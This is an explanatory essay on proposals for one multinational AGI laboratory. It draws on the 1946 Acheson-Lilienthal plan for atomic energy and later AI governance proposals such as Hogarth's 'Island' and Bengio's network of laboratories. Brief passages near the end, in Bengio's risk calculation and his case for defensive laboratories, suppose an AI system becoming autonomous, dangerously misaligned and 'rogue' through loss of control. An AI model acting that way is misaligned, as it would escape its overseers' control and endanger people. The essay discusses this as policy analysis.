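# Proposals for a single multinational AGI project, and what they take from the 1946 plan for atomic energy

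## The 1946 plan for an Atomic Development Authority

Since 2017, researchers, campaigners and officials have proposed that countries build the most advanced artificial intelligence together, in one international laboratory or consortium. Under the more far-reaching proposals, no one else in the world would be allowed to build it. The idea has a precedent in nuclear policy. In March 1946, advisers to the US State Department proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international agency that would own and run all dangerous nuclear work worldwide. Governments never set up the agency, but people who work on AI policy have studied the plan for lessons, including Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) in *International Control of Powerful Technology*.

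Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI able to do essentially all the intellectual work that people do. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, whether or not they amount to AGI. Developers make these models by training them, which takes a great deal of computing power, or compute. Running a model afterwards takes additional compute. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model.

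### The board of consultants

In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada declared that atomic energy needed international control, and in January 1946 the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to establish it. To prepare an American proposal for the commission, Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, his under secretary. Its members included Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had both advised the president on science, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb.

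Acheson's committee gave the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency, chaired the group. The other members were Chester Barnard, president of a telephone company; Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory; Charles Thomas of the chemical firm Monsanto; and Harry Winne of General Electric. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, names Oppenheimer as the primary author of their report.

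Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) write in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that they at first expected only to list options with their strengths and limits. They visited Los Alamos and the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and within about a month they agreed on the essentials of a single plan. The whole job, including the writing, took a little over seven weeks. The State Department published the report on 28 March as a basis for discussion, explicitly not as policy, and it became known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

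### Why inspection was not enough

Most people who looked for a way to deal with the bomb in those months came up with the same plan, in which nations would promise not to make atomic weapons and international inspectors would check that they kept the promise. The consultants also started with this plan.

They gave it up largely because generating electricity from atomic energy takes much the same mines, refineries and reactors as making bombs. A bomb needs either uranium-235, a scarce form of uranium that huge plants separate from the common form, or plutonium, which a reactor (then called a "pile") makes from uranium. The consultants wrote in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that if nations may own all the facilities and have only promised not to make bombs, security depends entirely on their good faith.

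The consultants did not think inspectors could make up for that. They argued that an agency that only inspects will fall behind the science, and that nobody can look for a factory that works on a principle he has never heard of. But they gave more weight to the human problems than to the technical ones. The job would consist of auditing and hunting for bad faith, and the physicists and engineers who could do it well would not want it. It would also take a great many people. By one estimate, a single nationally run diffusion plant (a factory that separates uranium-235 by forcing uranium gas through porous barriers) would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as meters, keep track of where scientists and probably students were working, and see some industrial secrets. The consultants expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would.

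Rivalry between nations lay behind these difficulties. A government that suspects its neighbour of cheating has a reason to start a secret programme, and foreign officials asking questions keep the suspicion alive. Countries were already competing for the few rich deposits of uranium, which made the rivalry worse.

The plan made violations easier to identify, without requiring better inspectors, by changing what inspectors had to look for. If any country may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors have to establish what each mine's output is for. If only an international agency may mine uranium, a mine run by anyone else is itself a violation. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called this a "red light", meaning that other governments need not wait for proof that someone is going to misuse the ore. The same reasoning applies to reactors and separation plants.

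The consultants added that a secret programme from mine to bomb, on a scale that mattered, would need so many large and unusual installations that no country could hide it. Apart from the figure of 300, this part of the case rests on the judgement of five men who knew large organisations or nuclear physics well. The Authority was never built, so their judgement was never tested.

### "Safe" and "dangerous" work

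Such a scheme works only if someone can say which activities are dangerous. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls an activity dangerous if it solves one of the three main problems in making a bomb, either as it stands or after a subtle alteration. The problems are getting the raw material, turning it into enough uranium-235 or plutonium of suitable quality, and making a weapon out of that.

Four activities counted as dangerous under this test: prospecting for, mining and refining uranium (and, to a lesser extent, thorium, a metal that can serve as nuclear fuel only alongside uranium); enriching uranium (raising its share of uranium-235); running the reactors that make plutonium and the plants that extract it; and research on atomic explosives. Mining was included, even though ore is a long way from a bomb, because a step could count as dangerous without being sufficient to produce a weapon.

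Work counted as safe if, with a little supervision, it could not physically contribute to a weapon, whatever its operators intended. Radioactive tracers for medicine and research were the clearest case. Small research reactors also counted as safe, because even many of them together would hold and produce too little material to matter. The consultants were less sure about power reactors of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts, but classed them as safe if they burned specially treated fuel and contained no fresh uranium or thorium from which new bomb material could form. An owner who diverted the fuel from one of these reactors might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons from it.

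The safe power reactors depended on the dangerous plants for fuel, and those plants produce usable heat while making it. The consultants expected about one kilowatt from a dangerous plant for every kilowatt from a safe one, so roughly half of all atomic power would belong to the international monopoly. They also expected new discoveries to move the line between safe and dangerous activities, in either direction, and thought that an agency unqualified to redraw it would not deserve confidence.

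### The seven features of the Authority

Seven elements of the consultants' design matter for the later proposals about AI, which adopt some of them and drop others. The consultants did not number the elements themselves.

1. Nations and their citizens lose the legal right to do dangerous work. A treaty against atomic bombs forbids a use. The consultants wanted to forbid the activity itself, to governments and companies alike, whatever purpose they gave for it. The rule would bind the United States too. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* they spelled out that, with the plan in full operation, no nation would legally own atomic weapons, stocks of bomb material or raw material, or the plants that make them.

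2. An international body owns and operates the dangerous work, and does not merely inspect it. Plants like those at Oak Ridge and at Hanford, where the Americans made plutonium, would belong to the Authority. An owner can build with control in mind. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* the consultants suggested that the Authority might leave alone an ore deposit that was awkward to audit, or pick the separation method that was easiest to watch. Its engineers would also visit the licensed plants of other owners, and would learn more by giving technical help than a policeman could by asking questions. The consultants foresaw no large-scale inspection except of raw materials. If the Authority suspected a site that it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the country concerned to let it in.

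3. It controls the raw material from the mine onwards. The Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, do all the mining and refining, hold the stockpiles and keep surveying the world for more. This was to be its first job, and everything else waited on it. It was possible at all only because uranium is the one natural material that can keep a nuclear chain reaction going. Barnard and colleagues conceded that if atomic energy could come from clay or iron the problem would be vastly more difficult. They were right about the physics, but the geology was less kind: by the 1950s, as Summerscales notes, uranium had turned out to be more abundant than people had believed, and control of the mines no longer looked workable.

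4. Safe work stays in national and private hands, under licence. The consultants considered a total monopoly and rejected it. It would chafe, they thought, and might in time cost the security scheme its support. They also feared that an agency with no outside colleagues would turn into an inbred bureaucracy. So universities, firms and governments could do everything on the safe side of the line. The Authority would keep title to all fissionable material (material whose atoms can split in a chain reaction) and lease it out, and the lease would carry a right of access. A country that wanted a research reactor would send in the design, get advice and approval, and sign for the fuel.

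5. The body does its own research, including research on explosives. An agency with only police duties would soon know too little to recognise a new danger. The consultants' main example was the awkward one of bomb research. A ban on it would be hard to enforce, they thought, and dangerous in itself, because nobody yet knew what was possible. They would not leave it to rival nations either. That left the Authority, which would have run the world's only lawful laboratory for atomic explosives. Research had a second use, in recruitment, since good scientists would neither join nor stay in an organisation that did nothing but police.

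6. Plants and stockpiles are spread among countries, so that seizing them gives no decisive gain. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* the consultants admitted that the Authority could not defend its plants against the country around them, and that a United Nations guard would be little more than a token. Protection would come from geography. If one country seized what stood on its soil, others would have similar plants on theirs, and they would have time to use them, because the seizing country would need a year or more to make enough bombs to influence a war. Strategy would therefore decide which countries got the dangerous plants, and a host could choose only the site within its borders. In 1946 the plants that worried other nations all stood in the United States. The rule meant building more of them abroad, presumably in the Soviet Union among other places.

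7. The leading state hands over its knowledge and plants in stages. Information would go first to the negotiators, then to the new Authority in instalments: most of the remaining science at its founding, industrial know-how when it took over production, and the construction of the bomb last of all. Physical control would follow a similar order, from raw materials to production to explosives.

Acheson's committee, whose covering letter Barnard and colleagues printed at the front, paid closest attention to the seventh feature. The committee estimated that the first disclosures might shorten a well-equipped country's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year. It also stressed that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the start, or at any particular date. Other countries would therefore open their territory to the Authority's geologists while the United States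 still had its weapons. If the arrangement broke down halfway, the United States would be ahead, and its plants would still be on its own soil.

The consultants defended all this as trading away a monopoly that the United States was going to lose anyway. They estimated that it would last between five and twenty years. Officials had been guessing since the war. In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, Wu (1972) records that Bush and Conant expected the Soviet Union to need three to four years to develop a bomb, while Groves expected it to need twenty; it took about four.

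### Denaturing

The fourth feature depended on a technique called denaturing. To open power reactors to private owners, the Authority had to lease out fuel that was useless, or nearly useless, for bombs. The consultants believed it could do this by denaturing the fuel, which means mixing in another isotope of the same element (a form of the element with a different atomic weight). The mixture still works in a reactor but makes a poor explosive, and ordinary chemistry cannot separate the isotopes because they react in the same way.

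Reversing denaturing takes a separation plant like the one at Oak Ridge, though smaller, so denaturing only delays a country that wants bombs. Newspapers claimed more for denaturing than the consultants had, and Groves called together twelve of the project's leading scientists, including Oppenheimer, to correct the record. The Department of State published their conclusions on 9 April in a press release on *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). They estimated that a country that first had to build the plant would probably need one to three years to treat enough material for a significant number of bombs, while one that already had a plant would need only some months. They considered it unwise to count on even a year's warning unless other nations could be reasonably sure that no such plant existed.

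The scientists added that for some materials denaturing would not rule out a weapon, only make it much less effective. They still expected the technique to help within the larger scheme, but said that no system could rely on it alone. The consultants had also warned that better methods of making explosives might one day make denatured fuel usable in bombs. Licensed power reactors were therefore safe only while the Authority controlled every separation plant, so the plan's fourth feature depended on the first two.

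### Baruch, Gromyko and the end of the effort

The consultants left several questions to the diplomats, including how to compensate mine owners and how to finance the Authority in its first years. They suggested that a United Nations body, perhaps the Security Council, might oversee it roughly as committees of Congress oversee an American agency. They wrote nothing about punishment. *Negotiating International Control*, the Department of Energy's official history, says they left it out on purpose, to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American case. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech to the UN commission on 14 June, Baruch kept most of the design, but he asked for "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities where the consultants had insisted on ownership. He also added swift and certain penalties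 for offences such as holding a bomb illegally, seizing one of the Authority's plants or running a dangerous project without a licence. Each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could normally veto such penalties, but Baruch wanted no veto to protect a violator. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the system of control, including punishments, was in effective operation.

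Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. According to a cable home from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), his draft treaty required countries to renounce the use, production and possession of atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of signing. A committee would consider policing and sanctions. Gromyko refused to weaken the veto. Moscow softened its position slightly that autumn, when, as Soviet documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show, Stalin approved an offer of permanent international inspection within the Security Council system. Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* that on 30 December 1946 the commission adopted a report along American lines by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council could not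 agree on it and sent the question back. Wu traces the talks through a declared impasse in May 1948 and a Soviet veto that summer to their suspension in November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had exploded its own nuclear device. Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 with the narrower job of regulation and oversight, and the dangerous plants stayed under national control.

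## 2017–2022: First calls for a shared AI laboratory

The first proposals for a shared AI laboratory were modeled on CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, and took nothing from the 1946 plan for atomic energy. Governments join CERN to share the cost of particle accelerators that few of them could afford alone. CERN has no monopoly on particle physics, which any country may pursue elsewhere.

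### Marcus and the European network

In a *New York Times* essay of 29 July 2017, Gary Marcus, a professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, called for a CERN-like effort in AI because he thought research had stalled. Deep learning, then the fashionable technique, finds statistical patterns in large amounts of data. Marcus thought it was good at telling dog breeds apart but useless for anything that needs a theory of how the world works. Some of the best image-recognition systems could still mistake a pattern of yellow and black stripes for a school bus, and no machine could read as reliably as an eleven-year-old.

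Marcus partly blamed the way research was organised. A machine that reads has to parse sentences, connect them with other knowledge and work out what the writer left unsaid. He wrote that each of those problems would take a single university laboratory a lifetime. Companies had the money but spent it on narrow problems such as where to place advertisements. Marcus had worked in both universities and companies, and Uber had recently bought his start-up. He envied CERN's thousands of scientists, billions of dollars and habit of sharing results. OpenAI, by comparison, had about 50 staff. He proposed an international mission to teach machines to read, ideally one that made AI a public good.

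The essay does not call for restricting work elsewhere or discuss safety. Marcus had little reason to argue from danger, since his complaint was that the technology was weak. Seven weeks earlier he had told a conference in Geneva that strong AI was much further off than many people believed, according to TelecomTV's *Reality check* (2017). His view of companies now looks wrong, because corporate laboratories went on to build models that read and summarise text very well. Later advocates of a joint laboratory therefore needed a different reason for it.

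In Europe the idea became part of a campaign for research funding. CLAIRE, a network of AI researchers that wants Europe to excel in the field, says in *CERN for AI* that the proposal has been a signature element of its vision since 2018. It calls for large investment in publicly owned and operated computing infrastructure, along with research and "pre-competitive development", meaning work done before companies build rival products. The term implies that companies would keep competing, so this too is a shared laboratory without a monopoly. CLAIRE justifies the proposal by European excellence and does not mention safety.

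CLAIRE also keeps a list of uses of "CERN for AI" and similar phrases. The earliest is in a report on the Geneva conference where Marcus spoke. The label spread quickly among people with quite different aims. By the end of 2018 the list includes an OECD Forum article, India's national AI strategy and a Foresight Institute white paper on AGI and the great powers.

### Stanford's institute for allies

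The most detailed design of these years came from the United States. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body, recommended that the country set up a Multilateral AI Research Institute (MAIRI) with its allies. At Stanford University, Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) turned the recommendation into a blueprint in *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*. Lawrence had worked on the original idea at the commission.

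Under the proposal, MAIRI would run a laboratory for basic and applied research and for work on how to govern AI. It would also bring people together through conferences, workshops, residencies and fellowships. It would be housed at an established academic institution in the United States, because a university already has laboratories and administrators and could protect the institute's independence. Satellite centres might follow. The National Science Foundation, which funds much American academic research, would be the main sponsor, working with the State Department.

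Membership would be open to "like-minded" governments, which would share the costs and negotiate a founding agreement on the institute's values, governance, security rules and research agenda. Zhang and colleagues worried about discrimination, loss of privacy, surveillance and censorship, and that authoritarian governments might set the world's standards for AI. They hoped joint research would show that technology built on democratic values could be just as powerful and profitable. They also expected MAIRI to reinforce American leadership.

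They argue for pooling mainly because data, computing power and skilled people were getting harder to obtain, and members could share them. They also cite a Georgetown University analysis of research from ten countries and regions between 2010 and 2019, which found that papers with authors from four or more countries were the most likely to be highly cited. This is weaker evidence for pooling than it looks, since researchers who are already strong and well funded probably find foreign partners more easily.

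Zhang and colleagues use CERN to illustrate the economics of sharing, but they intended MAIRI to be smaller than CERN, whose main accelerator alone cost an estimated $4.75 billion. They expected members to build up their own national capabilities through the institute, whereas the 1946 consultants wanted nations to give up such capabilities. The 1946 plan also depended on the Soviet Union taking part, while MAIRI was designed to work without America's rivals.

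### The Baruch Plan in *Superintelligence*

The atomic precedent entered the literature on advanced AI earlier and separately. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, considered what might happen if one project built AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. He thought that project might gain enough of a lead to form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top.

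Bostrom draws a rough historical parallel with the American nuclear monopoly of 1945–1949. The United States could have threatened to bomb any country that started a nuclear programme, and carried out the threat if necessary. Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both argued for something like this. Or it could have traded its monopoly for a strong international government, a United Nations without vetoes that alone held nuclear weapons. Bostrom presents the Baruch Plan as a version of this more benign option. He blames its failure on Stalin, who saw that other countries could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies.

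That is one paragraph in a discussion of what a winner might do once it has a monopoly. A page or two earlier, Bostrom discusses how countries might build AI together and cites the International Space Station, the Human Genome Project and CERN's Large Hadron Collider as precedents.

Bostrom finds these joint projects only partly reassuring, because the partners mostly wanted to share costs. A country that thought it could build superintelligence alone would be tempted to try. Another might stay out for fear that its partners would take what they learned home to a secret national programme. Bostrom recalls the Reykjavík summit of 1986, where Ronald Reagan offered to share American missile defence technology with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him, because the Americans would not even share milking machines. Bostrom concludes that governments might need a close and trusting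 relationship before they could collaborate on anything so important.

Bostrom considered what it would take to stop AI work outside "specially authorized institutions", which is close to the idea of an exclusive project. He thought that watching only the few richest projects would not be enough, because many small groups and individuals could also make some progress with a personal computer, or with pen and paper for some of the theory. Most serious researchers would leave a trail of papers, degrees and forum posts, but a secret project could pose as an ordinary software company, and detecting it would require a skilled person to read its code. Training a frontier model now takes far more computing hardware than a personal computer, so governments have something larger to look for than Bostrom expected.

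His joint project did not depend on a ban, though. He thought that if enough countries pooled their resources, they would have a good chance of finishing first, especially if their rivals had to stay small to escape notice.

Later in the book, Bostrom treats collaboration as a remedy for racing. According to *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, he argues that competing teams may sacrifice safety to win. Collaboration would slow the work, spread ideas about safety and probably distribute the benefits more fairly. He suggests that an international project might need to be almost completely isolated from the outside world. It would be best to start early, while nobody knows who stands to gain most, but at that stage few governments see the need. In the meantime, he proposes that people could adopt the principle that superintelligence should be developed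 only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals.

Members of the reading group also raised objections. Miles Brundage, who works on AI policy, replied that a highly secretive international effort makes less sense if progress turns out to be long and incremental. A software developer in the group doubted that an international collaboration could write good software, and suggested that one small team write the code while teams from elsewhere check it for flaws.

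### What Zaidi and Dafoe drew from the 1940s

In March 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe published a much longer study of the atomic precedent at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed. They cover roughly 1943 to 1951 and compare seven proposals, from the physicist Niels Bohr's July 1944 memorandum to President Roosevelt to Gromyko's draft treaty of June 1946. They work mostly from other historians' books, above all Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon*, and say more about the American government than the Soviet one because historians have written more about the American side.

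They are frank about the limits of a single case. One large shock could have changed the outcome, so they advise against treating the failure itself as the main evidence. They look instead at how people during those years used information, formed beliefs and chose strategies, and they draw nine lessons:

1. Extreme proposals can become official policy if a technology is shocking enough and ordinary politics seems to have failed.
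2. People support international control for different reasons, and they change their minds. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, at first wanted Moscow to liberalise in return for atomic information. By September 1945, just before he retired, he had dropped the condition.
3. Control may need the support of "realists", who think in terms of power and national interest. Their support is fickle. Baruch gave up on control soon after the talks stalled.
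4. Secrecy gives power to whoever controls the information, and often makes decisions worse. In January 1946 military planners assumed they could call on 196 atomic bombs. At the end of that year the United States had about seven.
5. Public opinion matters, but it is easy to sway and not always consistent. In September 1945 about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, while 90% thought the country could not keep it for long.
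6. Technical experts can shape policy, though opponents may dismiss them as naive. Oppenheimer taught the other consultants the physics, but he made a poor impression on Truman, who later called him a "cry-baby scientist".
7. Governments muddle through. Byrnes set up Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic policy out of the hands of Congress. Baruch changed its plan partly because he refused to be a mere "messenger boy".
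8. A workable scheme is hard to agree on, even when the politics are favourable.
9. Attempts at cooperation carry risks of their own. American negotiators could have given away technical information, and inspectors in the Soviet Union could have found targets for an American attack.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have rescued the plan in 1946. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to Stalin like a threat to his country's survival. The order of the steps was also a problem, because each step favored one side. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its uranium and the state of its research, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue. Stalin had also committed himself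 to a bomb after August 1945. Zaidi and Dafoe think only very different circumstances could have changed the result, such as Stalin's death that autumn or two powers of equal military strength. Nobody can test those guesses, but the conflict between openness and security would arise in any scheme where rivals inspect each other.

Zaidi and Dafoe add a section, outside the nine lessons, on the people, including several American generals, who wanted to enforce an American nuclear monopoly by attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. The reasons they give for why this did not happen include a war-weary public, poor intelligence about where the Soviet plants were, and a shortage of bombs (13 at the end of 1947).

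### How far the comparison holds

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that nuclear technology is in several ways a poor analogy for AI. They list seven differences between the technologies themselves:

| | Nuclear technology, 1943–1951 | AI, as of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | States controlled and funded the work | Mainly private companies, likely to continue whatever governments do |
| Openness | Heavily guarded, though the basic science was widely known | International, widely held and public |
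| Economic use | Of unclear value, and in use in only a few places | Already a major technology worldwide, with lower barriers to entry |
| Visibility of the danger | Fairly easy to understand | Accident risks are subtle, depend on theory or sound fantastic |
| Safety | Accidents are probably easier to manage | Harder, because AI systems are complex and adaptive |
| Verification | Outsiders can detect tests and missile deployments, and controlling supplies disrupts little industry | Harder on both counts |
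| Strategic value | Levels off once a country can retaliate after any attack | No obvious limit |

They do not work through how each difference would affect a body modelled on the Atomic Development Authority, but some consequences are clear. In 1946 the American plants belonged to the government, which could have handed them over without taking any company's main business. An AI authority with the same powers would have to take over or shut down the most valuable work of private firms. It would also struggle to copy the rule that made any unauthorised mine a warning sign, because so many people have lawful uses for AI.

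The last row of the table may matter most. A country that can already destroy any attacker gains little from more bombs, so it can safely stop building them. If better AI always brings a further advantage, no country reaches that point, and each always has a reason to leave a joint project or cheat on it.

The historical setting was also different, though not always in ways that make agreement on AI harder. The negotiators of 1946 had just lived through a world war and seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas a future technology may do no visible harm before governments have to decide. But Zaidi and Dafoe thought today's great powers knew more about each other, and had less sharply opposed interests, than the United States and the Soviet Union did.

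One finding that applies more directly to AI is that international control is easier when people can cleanly separate a technology's dangerous uses from its useful ones and check that they stay separate. The 1946 consultants relied on denaturing for this. Zaidi and Dafoe call that reliance misguided and think people could plausibly have recognized this at the time. Anyone who wants to leave "safe" AI in private hands while an international body runs the rest needs a more reliable way to separate the two.

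Zaidi and Dafoe make recommendations about how to make policy, but do not propose an institution for AI. They say experts should help draft proposals and spend time learning the politics and finding allies. Coalitions should be open to cynics as well as idealists. Officials close to retirement may be worth approaching, because they can back an idealistic policy at little risk to themselves. Governments should think hard before making more information secret. Zaidi and Dafoe leave open how activists organised and funded their work, which arguments swayed the public, and why the armed services reacted as they did. They also suggest studying other cases, including the naval treaties of the 1920s and the later conventions on biological and chemical weapons.

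None of these writers combined the two ideas into an exclusive AI laboratory modelled on the 1946 Authority. Bostrom discussed most of the parts within a few pages of each other: a joint project, a ban on unauthorised work and the Baruch Plan. The phrase "a digital version of the Baruch plan" appears in Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an undated article in which the magazine's editor, Ben Walker, retells Bostrom's chapter. But Walker imagines one dominant country that keeps its superintelligent system and persuades the others to give up theirs, whereas under the 1946 plan the dominant country would also have given up its monopoly.

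## Early 2023: From shared research to exclusive development

Gary Marcus wanted a joint laboratory in 2017 because he thought AI was too weak, but by the spring of 2023 some people wanted one because they feared AI would soon be too powerful. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Over the next six months, proposals for shared research began to include limits on who else could build the most powerful systems.

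### What changed after GPT-4

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, had long assumed that the danger was far off. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. In June 2023, he wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had led him to shorten his estimate of the time until superhuman AI from 20–100 years to 5–20 years. In July, he told a US Senate subcommittee that Hinton and LeCun had also revised their estimates (*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, 2023).

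Much of the recent progress had come from using more compute. In *A New National Purpose* (2023), the former British prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague noted that GPT-4 used about 200 times as much compute as AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion Go player in 2016. The compute that models used was doubling roughly every six months. At that pace, models a decade later would use a million times more, though Blair and Hague doubted that the pace would fully hold.

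On 29 March more than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk, signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in developing more powerful AI (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*). Bengio also signed it. Two months later he and Hinton joined the heads of AI companies in a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun, then at Meta, publicly disagreed with both. A pause would not settle who should build the next model when it ended.

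### An open facility or a closed island

LAION, a German association that produces open datasets for training AI, replied to the pause letter the same day with a petition. It asked the European Union, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and other willing countries to build a public supercomputing centre comparable to CERN, with at least 100,000 accelerators (chips suited to AI work). That was a lot of hardware for the public sector. Blair and Hague calculated that in 2026 the British state would have only about as much compute as OpenAI had needed to train GPT-4 in 2022.

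*Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research* (Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) proposed the centre mainly to make AI research more open. The centre would publish its models and let researchers examine the training data, which they cannot do when a company only lets them query its model. Small firms and public bodies could then adapt the models and keep control of the weights. The petition opposed slowing down AI research, arguing that companies and governments would carry on in secret while public researchers lost the chance to check advanced systems for dangers.

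Their one concession to secrecy was to include safety laboratories in the centre, with graded security levels like those for biological research. Recognised experts could do high-risk work there under rules set by democratic institutions. The laboratories would study developments that, by broad scientific consensus, would predictably do serious harm, and publish their findings. This is the weakest part of the plan, because in 2023 the leading researchers disagreed about which developments would do serious harm, and nobody can recall a model's weights after publishing them.

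LAION's petition did not seek a monopoly, so it did not need a body to enforce one. Open Future's *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* (2023) presented it as an alternative to the moratorium. The petition attracted 3,627 signatures, and openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023) lists it as unsuccessful.

Two weeks after the petition appeared, Ian Hogarth used the CERN comparison to argue for nearly the opposite policy. Hogarth, who invested in AI start-ups and co-wrote the annual State of AI Report, warned in a *Financial Times* essay of "God-like AI" that people might be unable to control or understand. According to Longreads' summary of the essay, *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023), he urged companies to work together instead of competing, spend more on safety research and accept some government oversight.

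Hogarth also sketched an exclusive project, which he called "the Island". Experts trying to build such a system would work in one highly secure facility, cut off from outside networks. All other attempts would be illegal, and a system could leave the Island for commercial use only when it was provably safe. Hogarth left enforcement to a future agreement among laboratories and countries, which he expected to require unusual political will.

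He cited CERN as a precedent for an intergovernmental body that does research without a profit motive, while LAION cited it as a large machine that many countries pay for and many scientists use. CERN fits LAION's proposal better because it has no monopoly to enforce. The Atomic Development Authority would have had a monopoly, which makes it a much closer precedent for the Island than CERN is.

By June the label was also appearing in British politics. Blair and Hague proposed Sentinel, a national laboratory that would research and test safe AI and eventually serve as the "brain" of a British and an international regulator. Times Higher Education's *Blair and Hague urge creation of new national AI laboratory* quotes them as saying it would "loosely resemble a version of Cern for AI". Sentinel would have worked with private companies and left them free to build their own models. CLAIRE's list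 of uses of the phrase includes a letter printed in the *Financial Times* that June, which dismissed talk of a CERN for AI as rhetoric.

The British government also made Hogarth chair of its new Foundation Model Taskforce, which had £100 million to spend. To address conflicts of interest, he agreed to measures that included selling his holdings in companies that build foundation models, according to the government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023). The taskforce was a national body with no power to stop anyone else's work.

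### OpenAI's two options

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, which had built GPT-4, published *Governance of superintelligence* on 22 May 2023. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They wanted the leading developers to coordinate. For example, major governments could set up a project "that many current efforts become part of", or everyone could agree to limit how fast the most advanced AI improves each year, with a new organisation to back the agreement.

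Altman and his colleagues give the joint project half a sentence. They do not say which governments would run it, who would own the models, or whether a company could refuse to join. They refer to "many current efforts" rather than all of them, so they raise the possibility of a merger without asking for a monopoly.

They say more about inspection, proposing that any project above a certain level of capability, or of resources such as compute, come under an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they deployed and secured their models. Tracking compute and energy use would help it find these projects. Companies could start by adopting some of the rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then make them law. Below the threshold, companies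 and open-source developers would need no licences or audits of this kind.

The exemption resembles the line that the 1946 consultants drew between dangerous and safe work. For projects above the line, though, OpenAI proposed the kind of inspection scheme that the consultants had given up. A large training run would not be a violation in itself, so inspectors would have to judge whether each large project was safe.

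Altman and his colleagues rejected a complete halt to superintelligence development, arguing that it would take something like a global surveillance regime and that even this might fail. The same objection applies to an exclusive project, since somebody would have to stop everyone outside it. It also applies to their own speed limit, which would work only if somebody could detect and restrain any developer who exceeded it.

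### Why Bengio wanted several laboratories

Bengio's June FAQ comes close to asking for an exclusive project. He thought it would be safest for neutral international organisations to control the most powerful systems, and called this "a combination of IAEA and CERN for AI". The organisations would keep the code and weights secret, and governments would watch for undercover projects in other countries and punish them. He wanted to restrict access only when a system was superhuman and had not been shown to be safe.

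He sets out the risk as a rough calculation. Readers estimate four probabilities:

- P_A: within ten years, people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- P_B: if so, someone will deliberately tell such a system to do something catastrophic.
- P_C: if so, someone will instruct one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its users did not intend.
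- P_D: if either happens, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

The overall risk is then about P_A × [1 − (1 − P_B)(1 − P_C)] × (1 − P_D).

Bengio adds that cutting access by a factor of 1,000 would cut the risk by almost as much. That is true only if misuse is already unlikely overall. If a million people have access and each has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, a disaster is almost certain. With 1,000 people the chance is still nearly 10%, so the risk falls only about tenfold. The calculation also assumes that the ban works and that the people who keep access are no more reckless than the rest.

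Restricting access lowers the middle term of the formula. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (September 2023), Bengio aimed to lower the last term, the chance that defences fail. He proposed a network of laboratories in democratic countries that would develop safe AI systems to defend people against "rogue" ones, whether the danger came from a system's operators or from a loss of control. He called this a Plan B because he expected some countries to regulate badly and some people to ignore the rules.

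Bengio wanted more than one laboratory for several reasons. If a single democracy held the most advanced AI and its political system collapsed, everyone would be in danger; with a network, other members would have comparable systems. If one laboratory produced a rogue AI, by accident or on purpose, that AI would face several others at least as capable. Bengio also thought research goes better when groups try different approaches and share results but still compete a little. He pointed out that early advances in deep learning came from just a few laboratories.

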